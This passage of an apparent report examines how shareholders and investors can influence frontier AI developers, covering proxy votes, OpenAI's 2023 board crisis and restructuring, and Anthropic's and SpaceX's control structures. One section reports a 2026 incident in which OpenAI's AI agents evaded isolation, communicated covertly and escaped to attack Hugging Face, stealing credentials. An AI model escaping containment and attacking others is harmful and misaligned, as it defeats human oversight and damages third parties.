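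Reporting votes by share class would replace the estimates above with actual counts, without reducing the founders' voting power. This would be most useful at Alphabet, where uncertainty about the Class B shares changes the figure for equal voting by 14 points. Some filers say they mainly want to signal concern. Kelly Poole of the advocacy group As You Sow told Raimonde (2026), in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals*, that a proposal is "less about the specific percentage win". Even so, a board can dismiss 12% support more easily than 38%.

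### Microsoft, where no founder blocks a majority

Founder control does not seem to be the main reason AI proposals fail, because they have not done much better at Microsoft, which has a single class of shares. The most successful one there, the NLPC's data proposal, never won a majority. Its latest result was 13.4%, well below the 38% and 33% of outside votes it won at Alphabet and Meta in 2026. Amazon also has a single class of shares, and its best result for an AI proposal in 2026 was 18.4%.

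The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft may disclose more about its data and its vote took place six months before the others. Investors may also vote more freely when they know a founder will defeat the proposal. A fund manager can support an AI report at Meta to please clients without any risk that the proposal will pass. If so, outside support for these proposals would be lower if they could pass, and equal voting would change the results even less than the table suggests.

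Founder control nevertheless affects whether filers can win a vote. Vanguard, BlackRock and State Street together held 20.5% of Microsoft's shares in late 2024. Judging by recent counts, shareholders vote about two-thirds of all Microsoft shares on such proposals, so the three managers could cast roughly 30% of the vote. The human rights proposal won 26.3% in 2025. If all three managers opposed it then and later switched to supporting it, it would pass. At Alphabet, the three managers and every other Class A shareholder could vote together and still lose by two to one.

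## OpenAI and the investors who finance it

OpenAI's investors, unlike Microsoft's shareholders, have no right to put a question about AI to a vote. OpenAI has sold its shares only in private deals, so it does not send out a proxy statement, and Rule 14a-8 does not require it to publish shareholders' proposals. Unhappy investors cannot easily sell either, because a private company usually controls who may buy its shares.

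Investors in a private company bargain before they pay. In a funding round, they and the company agree on a price and often on other terms, such as a board seat, regular access to the accounts, a veto over a sale, or a right to their money back if the company breaks a promise. Some pay in instalments and can hold back the later ones. Investors have the most influence just before they pay, and the few who invest the largest sums hold most of it.

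OpenAI's early investors gave up much of the influence that investors usually have over a company. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and capped investors' profits. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in. The directors' duty was to OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The subsidiary's operating agreement advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

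### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, the largest investor, learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, although the nonprofit held only about 2% of the subsidiary's equity. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) takes that figure from Reuters. It was published by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, former staff and advocates to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose.

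Microsoft could not vote against the directors, so it offered jobs to OpenAI's leaders and staff. On November 20 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would lead a new AI team at Microsoft, and the company made clear that other OpenAI staff could join them. The offer was credible because Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and supplied its computing power. It could have continued much of the work itself and left the nonprofit in control of a company with hardly any employees. Semafor reported that Microsoft had so far provided only a fraction of its latest $10 billion commitment, much of it as credit for cloud computing.

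Other investors had fewer options. Reuters reported that some were considering suing the board, but they would have struggled to win because their investment terms put OpenAI's mission ahead of their profits. The venture capital firm Thrive Capital had more leverage. It had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt while Altman was out.

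That gave the staff a large financial reason to want Altman back. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They probably had other motives too, since many admired Altman and the board had barely explained its decision. Even Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, signed the letter. Late on November 21, OpenAI announced a deal under which Altman would return and three of those four directors would leave the board. The share sale later went ahead.

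The evidence is mixed on whether investors overruled a decision about safety, as people often describe the episode. A law firm reviewing the events for the new board concluded in March 2024 that trust had broken down and that worries about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. Helen Toner, a director who left, has since said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, the directors' complaint about candour was partly about safety. In either case, they could not use their legal control once the staff and the main supplier of computing power were ready to leave together.

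Microsoft then received a non-voting observer seat on the board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its partnership with OpenAI.

### Money that depended on a new structure

In the next two large funding rounds, investors secured contractual rights they had lacked in 2023. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion, in a round led by Thrive. According to press reports, investors could demand their money back if OpenAI did not become a for-profit company within two years. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI also set a condition, asking investors not to finance rivals such as Anthropic and xAI.

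SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed in March 2025 to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. SoftBank could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

In December 2024, OpenAI published a plan for a new public benefit corporation to run the business, while the nonprofit would pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain points out that the nonprofit would have had no more control over the company than any other minority shareholder. The plan would also have removed the caps on investors' profits.

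Former employees, charities and other critics objected, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control. OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that its board had decided this after consulting civic leaders and both attorneys general, but the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general.

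By the end of 2025 SoftBank had paid the rest of the money it had committed, even though the nonprofit remained in charge. Investors seem to have mainly wanted ordinary shares with no cap on profits, and to have been willing to accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors. OpenAI may already have wanted to remove the caps, since its managers needed far more capital than investors would supply under them. If so, the funding conditions did more to set a deadline than to change OpenAI's plans.

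### Who got what in October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on October 28, 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the ownership stakes as of that date, but later funding rounds have diluted them.

| Holder | Stake in October 2025 | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints every director and can remove them; its safety committee can halt the release of a model |
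| Microsoft | About 27% | Votes its shares; holds a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 |
| Current and former employees and other investors | 47% | Vote their shares |

The attorneys general agreed not to oppose the restructuring in return for about 20 commitments. On safety and security issues, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". The Safety and Security Committee is part of the foundation, and the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not on the company's board. The committee can stop a release even when the model meets the company's risk thresholds.

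The memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI contains further conditions. Most of the company's directors must be independent, and the company must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. Its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The foundation must give the office 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or to any weakening of its right to appoint directors.

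The rule on safety decisions limits the arguments an investor can usefully make to the company. The directors must ignore the argument that delaying a model will cost shareholders money, and also the argument that a model should be delayed because an accident would reduce the value of the shares. The investor would have to argue that the public could be harmed, which any outsider could do just as well.

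Shareholders have some power over who sits on the board. Not For Private Gain reports that the company's charter lets a two-thirds vote of the shareholders remove directors, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carried one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes in October 2025 would have required Microsoft's support, because the other holders had only 47% of the shares. Microsoft would also have needed about 84% of those shares on its side. The foundation would then have picked the replacement, so shareholders who removed a director they thought too cautious could not have installed one they preferred.

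The foundation also has a financial interest in growth. Besides its shares, it holds a warrant, a right to receive more of them if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which valued the company at $500 billion, so a tenfold rise would value it at $5 trillion or more. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the safety committee towards speed. The long period reduces the reward for rushing out any one model, but a warrant that pays only after tenfold growth makes a cautious strategy with steady returns less attractive to the foundation.

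### Whether the foundation's control is real

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen calls the foundation's control "illusory" because he sees no evidence that the nonprofit ever imposed its values on the business. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the two boards were almost identical and that the foundation's directors largely deferred to Altman. Directors who sit on both boards would have to dismiss themselves to discipline the company.

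However, in May 2026 Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the safety committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. Kolter said that nobody at the company had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) welcomes this but notes that OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed or why. Two short delays to minor products would mean much less than two long delays to the company's best models. But even two short delays are more than any shareholder has publicly obtained from a frontier AI developer.

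The same review found no sign that the foundation had staff to help the committee oversee the company. It also found that by September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second director who was to sit only on the foundation's board.

### Funders who wanted something other than growth

In the episodes of 2023 to 2025, investors mostly pushed for continuity under Altman and for larger returns. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder worried about catastrophic risks from AI, is a clear counterexample from before OpenAI had investors. In 2017 it pledged $30 million to the nonprofit to gain influence over safety, and its head, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. It had no shares whose value it might protect. By the time Karnofsky left in 2021, OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft, and a funder on Open Philanthropy's scale could no longer expect a board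 seat in return for its money.

Microsoft's record is less clear. Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety board to review new models before release, which in principle gave an investor a formal role in delaying them. But Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in late 2022 without waiting for the board's approval. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it.

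Employees are shareholders too, and some care a great deal about safety, but a private company has considerable power over what their shares are worth to them. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox revealed the practice, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take back anyone's shares. This kind of threat is much harder to carry out at a listed company, where shareholders can criticise the managers and sell their shares the next morning.

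### After the break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 investors had an obvious reason to ask OpenAI about safety. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and escaped onto the internet. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. Not For Private Gain also describes earlier warning signs, including a message board the agents had been using since May.

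OpenAI later slowed some training, promised new safeguards and said the foundation's safety committee would oversee its investigation. It restarted its largest training run on August 28. Not For Private Gain's review, published the following month, goes through each of OpenAI's commitments but records no investor asking for changes. This is weak evidence that investors stayed silent, because the review is about the foundation's duties and large investors can call Altman privately.

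OpenAI soon asked its investors for more money, which gave them a good opportunity to attach conditions. In September it sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of as much as $1.5 trillion. By the end of October it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion. 金融界's *OpenAI下调IPO前融资目标 估值降至1.25万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese press report, put SoftBank's contribution at only a few hundred million dollars. SoftBank had already invested about $65 billion in OpenAI, including $30 billion of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March.

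The investors' reasons appear to have been financial. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*, links the smaller commitments to a fall in AI shares. *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) describes investors' doubts about whether spending on data centres and chips would pay off, and does not mention the break-in. Some investors may have privately considered the break-in another reason to pay less.

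The shortfall is nevertheless useful evidence about the effect of refusing to invest. Investors reduced OpenAI's target by a third and its valuation by up to $250 billion within about two months, which no shareholder proposal has come close to doing. But OpenAI found replacement investors. Those from the United Arab Emirates, including the state-backed fund MGX, took the largest part, and OpenAI also planned to approach wealthy families. It had secured about $11 billion by early November. Investors who wanted a safety condition would have needed most of the others to insist on it too, including several governments' funds with their own reasons to stay close to a leading AI company.

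### Whether pressure on Microsoft can reach OpenAI

Ordinary investors can buy Microsoft shares and file shareholder proposals, so campaigners might hope to influence OpenAI through Microsoft's stake. They would have to persuade Microsoft's board, which would then have to persuade OpenAI. Microsoft cannot appoint an OpenAI director and could help remove one only with the support of many other shareholders. The stake is also small relative to Microsoft. It was worth about $135 billion at the October 2025 valuation, less than 4% of Microsoft's market value at the end of that year.

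Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI have given it more influence than its shares, but it has been giving up some of those rights. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, Microsoft kept access to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030, or until experts confirmed that OpenAI had built AGI, if that came sooner. OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, while Microsoft gave up its exclusive position as cloud supplier, according to Fortune (2025). Microsoft's licence had previously excluded AGI, so OpenAI's nonprofit could have kept such a system off the market without breaking its promises to Microsoft. The licence has covered AGI since October 2025, which weakened that safeguard.

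Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again in April 2026. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive* reports that OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total. OpenAI had already agreed to work with Amazon, which said it would invest $50 billion. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute that deal but did not go to court, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). OpenAI can now buy computing power elsewhere, so a threat by Microsoft to withhold it would be less serious than it was in 2023.

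Microsoft also has a strong reason not to slow OpenAI down. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. By the end of June, Microsoft had paid a total of only $11.9 billion into OpenAI. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026) estimates that OpenAI supplied roughly 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in the year to June. A Microsoft shareholder who wants OpenAI to delay a model is asking Microsoft to risk part of its own growth as well as that of one of its largest customers.

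A request about Microsoft's own conduct would be more promising. Microsoft decides which OpenAI models it sells and how thoroughly it tests them first, and its directors could tighten those tests without OpenAI's permission. If Microsoft refused to sell a model until it passed, OpenAI would lose some sales and credibility, but it could still release the model through ChatGPT or another cloud company. No AI proposal on Microsoft's ballots since 2023 has included such a request, so nobody knows how its shareholders would vote.

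### The planned listing

OpenAI confirmed on June 8, 2026, that it had filed confidentially for an IPO, shortly after Anthropic announced its own filing (Barmann, 2026, *OpenAI Has Filed For an IPO*). OpenAI set no date for the listing, though in August its finance chief still thought it could happen before 2027 if growth held up, according to Dina. On December 1, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had not yet completed its funding round.

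A company that files confidentially sends the SEC a draft prospectus, which it must publish at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors. Outsiders therefore cannot yet see what votes OpenAI's new shareholders would have. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation will keep its right to appoint and remove directors, and that the safety committee will keep its contractual powers after the listing. If both remain in place, public shareholders will be able to sue, sell and perhaps file proposals, but they will not elect the board.

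## Going public without giving up control: Anthropic and SpaceX

Anthropic sold 1,127 million shares to the public in November 2026 at $83 each, according to Anthropic (2026), and listed them on Nasdaq under the symbol ANT. The buyers got a claim on the company's profits but almost no say in how it is run. Anthropic limited their say by creating five classes of shares and a trust that chooses most of the directors. SpaceX, which listed in June, relies on a simpler structure built around Elon Musk.

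### The five share classes

The table is based on the registration statement Anthropic filed in October. The "general vote" covers everything put to shareholders at large, including three of the seven board seats and any shareholder proposals.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share; together 49.9% of the general vote |
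| N | Mainly strategic backers such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on a few specified matters |

The founders' Class F share gives them firmer control than the high-vote shares at Alphabet and Meta, because it carries 50.1% of the general vote regardless of how many shares Anthropic issues or the founders own. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder also has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. The seven now own about a tenth of the company. If they keep the pledge, they will own about 2% and still have a majority of the general vote.

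For now the founders' majority is larger than 50.1%, at about 57% of the vote. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares. Amazon, Google and the fund hold about a third of these, without votes. The founders' ordinary shares therefore make up about 15% of Class A and add about 7 points to their share of the vote. The shares sold to the public in November carry only about 5% of the vote.

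The founders decide how to vote the Class F share. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders would decide the outcome. This will rarely happen while all seven founders take part, because on a yes-or-no question one side always has at least four.

The Class F share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of Anthropic's seven founders still at the company. If only three were left, two of them could direct 50.1% of the vote. Those two could be Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president.

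### How Anthropic elects a director

Suppose all seven board seats are up for election. The general vote fills three, and the founders' candidates win those even if every other shareholder opposes them. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in Anthropic, fills the other four by voting its Class T share, and Class A holders have no vote on them. As the newsletter Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the trust and the founders together can therefore elect every director.

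The trust has limited control over one of its four board seats. The board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for this "designated" seat, or its decision to remove that director without alleging misconduct, and send the question to a vote of the employees. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes this rule.

The designated seat could decide who controls the board, because the trust and the founders each choose three of the other directors. If the two sides disagreed, the employees might determine which had the majority. Daniela Amodei also sits on the nominating committee, according to a Reuters report carried in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Nasdaq usually expects such a committee to consist of independent directors, but it exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder can elect most of the board. Anthropic qualifies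 because of the trust, and it used the exemption to give a founder a say over one of the trust's choices.

The trust had also left one of its board seats empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), traces how each director reached the board before the listing. Common shareholders had elected the two Amodeis, and investors from earlier funding rounds had elected Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Microsoft finance chief Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. Its fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May and remained so in late October. The trust had therefore chosen only half of the sitting directors, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tie, a problem the trust could solve by filling the seat.

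Outside investors also lost a reserved board seat when Anthropic went public. The company had set aside one seat for its preferred shareholders. A general shareholder vote now fills that seat, so the founders control it.

### Who chooses the trustees

The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the physicist Christopher Stubbs; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve.

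Anthropic (2026) describes the trustees as independent of its management and investors. But the founders helped pick the first trustees, who then helped pick their successors. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026) that this could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

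None of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. This criticism fairly describes the trustees' careers, though people without a technical background can still hire advisers and appoint directors who understand the risks.

The trust has only indirect influence over a particular model. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reports that the trust can stop company decisions. But Anthropic states in its filing, as Popular AI notes, that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees thought a planned release was dangerous, they could warn the company or replace directors. The new directors could then overrule the chief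 executive, but the model may be released before they can act. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release itself.

### How Anthropic could change the arrangement

Several parties would normally have to agree before Anthropic could weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, a charter change has to start with the board, and the trust chooses most of the board. Shareholders then vote, which gives the founders a veto. Delaware law also gives the trust, as the only holder of Class T shares, a separate vote on any change that would harm that class's rights in particular.

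Anthropic's earlier charters contained further protections. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a version with thresholds as high as 85% of the general votes. According to loops, the charter in force just before the listing allowed Class T to become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of other classes agreed.

The trust agreement, a separate document that governs the trust, may offer a way around these protections. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that large enough majorities of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. In October 2026, loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. If the power survived the listing and the Class F votes count towards it, Class A holders could not use it without the founders.

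Once the Class F share lapses, the board will divide into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the directors will face election each year. Companies once used this arrangement to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have since dropped it because it makes directors less responsive to shareholders. The Class T share has no expiry date. Even after the founders have gone, Class A holders would therefore gain influence slowly, and over only a minority of the board.

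### Backers with contracts instead of votes

Amazon and Google are strategic backers of Anthropic, meaning investors that are also suppliers, customers or partners of the company. After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google held 13.4%, according to Zinner, citing the final prospectus. Each stake was worth roughly $200 billion at the offer price. Neither company can vote its Class N shares on general matters, though the shares normally convert to voting Class A stock if an unaffiliated buyer acquires them.

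Anthropic sold another $26 billion of Class N shares privately when it listed. The buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. Five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. Microsoft now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

The backers' contracts could give them more influence than their shares do. Before the listing, Google had agreed to provide another $20 billion on certain conditions. Its share purchase counted for $10 billion of that, leaving $10 billion. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, and has paid $2.5 billion so far. Broadcom supplies equipment and offers loans to help pay the rent on it. According to *Anthropic's S-1*, which the share-trading platform Augment published before the filing, Amazon has committed up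 to $33 billion in total, some of it tied to milestones.

Anthropic also relies on a competitor for computing power to run its models. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reports that Anthropic has a contract to buy computing power from SpaceX, the owner of xAI, for $1.25 billion a month, or about $15 billion a year.

A supplier in this position could withhold a payment if Anthropic had not met its conditions, or demand concessions when a contract came up for renewal. Zinner cautions that having such rights does not show that anyone has used them to pressure Anthropic. Microsoft used its position as a supplier in November 2023, when it offered jobs to OpenAI's staff and helped bring Sam Altman back. No comparable episode at Anthropic has become public, but this is only weak evidence that its backers have not applied pressure, since most commercial bargaining is private.

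The contracts may also affect Anthropic's choices even if no one threatens it. If Anthropic deployed AMD's chips more slowly because it had paused a model, it would wait longer for AMD's next payment. Anthropic has also committed to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. A long pause would cut the revenue available to pay those bills. But the listing left Anthropic with about $117 billion after costs, so it now depends less on any one backer's next payment.

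The largest backers also have no obvious financial reason to ask for caution. Augment cites a *Fortune* report that roughly half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from the rising value of their stakes in Anthropic. Both companies would lose a great deal if a serious accident wrecked Anthropic, but for now they gain from its growth.

### Protection for safety or for the founders

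Anthropic planned to give its founders extra votes partly to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Defenders of the arrangement can argue, as defenders of founder control at Alphabet and Meta do, that a leader investors cannot remove is free to delay a dangerous product. In its filing, Anthropic calls the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

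This argument is stronger at Anthropic than at Meta. If Mark Zuckerberg judges a risk badly, nobody else can replace Meta's board. At Anthropic, trustees who own no shares choose most of the directors, and the law requires those directors to weigh the company's public purpose against profit. Investors therefore could not easily punish the company for a costly delay, and the founders would still answer to the board.

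The critics think the listing freed the founders from one check and left them able to weaken another. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and thinks they can overrule the trust with the employees' help. The designated seat makes this plausible, because a nominating committee that included a founder could reject the trust's candidate, and the employees could then choose someone friendlier to management.

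In a dispute over an expensive delay, Anthropic's employees might be a weaker safeguard than their formal independence suggests. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against the board, when a sale of their own shares was in doubt. Anthropic's staff may also admire their leaders and own valuable stock. Still, they might not side with the founders, and some joined because they worried about AI.

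The benefit of insulation also depends on how the founders plan to use it. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI do much of the work of building better AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also understands it to mean that Anthropic would slow the development of frontier models only as part of an industry-wide effort. If he is right, the founders' votes currently protect a strategy of keeping up with competitors, though they would also protect a decision to slow down if the founders changed their minds.

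The critics probably overstate how much safety oversight public shareholders would have provided. Shareholders with real power over a board have not used it to demand caution about frontier models, as the votes at Microsoft show. The lack of shareholder control would matter more if the founders and the trustees both misjudged a danger, because no outside shareholder could replace either group.

### SpaceX and Elon Musk

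SpaceX, which owns xAI's models, went public with no equivalent of Anthropic's trust. Its Class A shares carry one vote each and its Class B shares carry ten. Before the listing, Musk owned 12.3% of Class A and 93.6% of Class B, which gave him 85.1% of the votes, according to investingLive (2026). SpaceX expected the sale of new shares to reduce his share of the votes to about 82%.

Musk could keep control of SpaceX's board even if his share of the total vote fell below half. According to the company's *S-1/A*, the Class B shares alone elect a majority of the directors. Musk can choose that majority as long as he holds most of the Class B votes, and he can choose the remaining directors as long as he holds most of the votes of both classes combined. Only the Class B holders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, so in practice that decision is his.

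The Class B shares also have no expiry date. The Council of Institutional Investors objected in a letter to SpaceX that the shares lose their extra votes only when their owner transfers them (CII, 2026). Anthropic's Class F share can lapse as the founders leave, but the Council would presumably still prefer a fixed date.

Musk has far more of his own money at stake than Anthropic's founders. He owned 42.5% of SpaceX's equity before the listing, according to Particle News, while Anthropic's seven founders together owned about a tenth of their company. A fall in SpaceX's value would cost him a lot of money, so he has a financial reason to avoid an accident at xAI. But his larger stake also gives him more to gain from winning the race, and no trustee can overrule him if he misjudges the balance between the two.

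SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) states that the company is a Texas corporation. It moved there from Delaware in 2024 and, according to Fortune (2026), then adopted rules that make it harder to file proposals or run rival candidates for the board. Particle News reports that only a shareholder with at least $1 million in stock or a 3% stake can submit a proposal. Texas law lets listed companies adopt these minimums. A small religious order that can file a proposal at Microsoft probably could not file one at SpaceX.

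Outside shareholders hold only about 18% of the votes at SpaceX. If the company applies the Texas rule that anyone filing a shareholder proposal must solicit votes from holders of 67% of the voting power, nobody can comply without asking Musk for his vote.

SpaceX limits lawsuits as well. A shareholder needs 3% of the stock to sue directors on the company's behalf, according to Fortune, and Particle News reports that the bylaws send other claims to arbitration and bar class actions. An investor worried about xAI also cannot buy or sell it separately, and a SpaceX share is mostly an investment in rockets, satellites and Musk.

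### What a Class A holder of Anthropic can do

According to Lichtenberg, Anthropic warns in its filing that Class A holders will usually be unable to change the result of a vote. They can still vote, and the tally would show how many of them disagree with the founders, though readers would have to adjust it for the founders' votes and for unused votes, as at Alphabet and Meta. If the founders vote all their shares against a proposal and everyone else supports it, it will get about 43% of the votes cast. If 30% of the other votes are not cast, it will get only about 34%.

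Class A votes could be decisive in two situations. One is a deadlock among the founders, when the Class F votes follow the Class A split. The other is a charter change that would harm the rights of Class A in particular, because Delaware law gives the class its own vote on such a change. In both cases, Class A holders can mostly only accept or reject what others propose.

Investors who buy at the listing will have to wait before they can put a new question to a shareholder vote. Under Rule 14a-8, someone who bought $25,000 of shares at the listing (302 shares at the offer price) could file a proposal from November 2027. Someone who bought only $2,000 worth would have to wait until November 2029. The SEC may have abolished the rule by then, and Delaware law does not clearly guarantee shareholders the right to make non-binding requests.

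A Class A holder may do better to approach the trustees. They can replace three directors without anyone else's approval, and a fourth if the nominating committee or the employees agree, and they own no shares whose price might influence them. A large investor could ask them to appoint a director with experience in AI safety, which is a modest request and one they could grant. But the trustees have no duty to listen to shareholders in particular, and anyone else could make the same request.

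Some Class A holders may also be able to sue if Anthropic's published accounts and risk disclosures are misleading, or if the directors neglect the company's public purpose.

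## Shareholder lawsuits over AI risk

Meta's shareholders can sue Mark Zuckerberg even though he can outvote all of them combined. In July 2025 he was due to testify in a Delaware court, where shareholders accused him and other current and former Meta leaders of letting the company break a privacy agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer regulator. The regulator had fined the company $5 billion in 2019, after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The shareholders wanted the defendants to repay Meta about $8 billion for the fine and other costs. The two sides settled on the second day of the trial, before Zuckerberg took the stand, for an amount later revealed to be $190 million. The earlier suit over Facebook's non-voting shares had also ended just before he was due to testify, so the prospect of testifying under oath may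 be part of what makes these suits effective.

The Meta case was a derivative suit, which shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Shareholders can also bring securities suits over misleading statements. In a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic or OpenAI, they can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the company's purpose.

### The duty of oversight

The claim in a derivative suit belongs to the company, so the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder who wants to go ahead anyway must show that the board cannot judge the claim fairly, usually because too many of its members might be liable themselves.

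Delaware's test for failed oversight comes from a 1996 decision about Caremark, a health care company that prosecutors had accused of paying doctors for referrals. Directors breach their duty if they make no real attempt to set up a system for reporting serious risks to them, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings. Carelessness alone does not meet the test. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) quotes the courts' description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

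In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court showed in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that a plaintiff could meet the test. It let a suit proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, whose ice cream had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on general operations but decided for themselves whether to mention food safety. The court held that this was not enough for a risk that is "essential and mission critical", as JD Supra explains.

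### What Boeing's shareholders won

The closest safety precedent is a lawsuit that public pension funds from New York and Colorado filed against Boeing's directors and officers. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after software that relied on a single faulty sensor pushed their noses down. The crashes killed 346 people.

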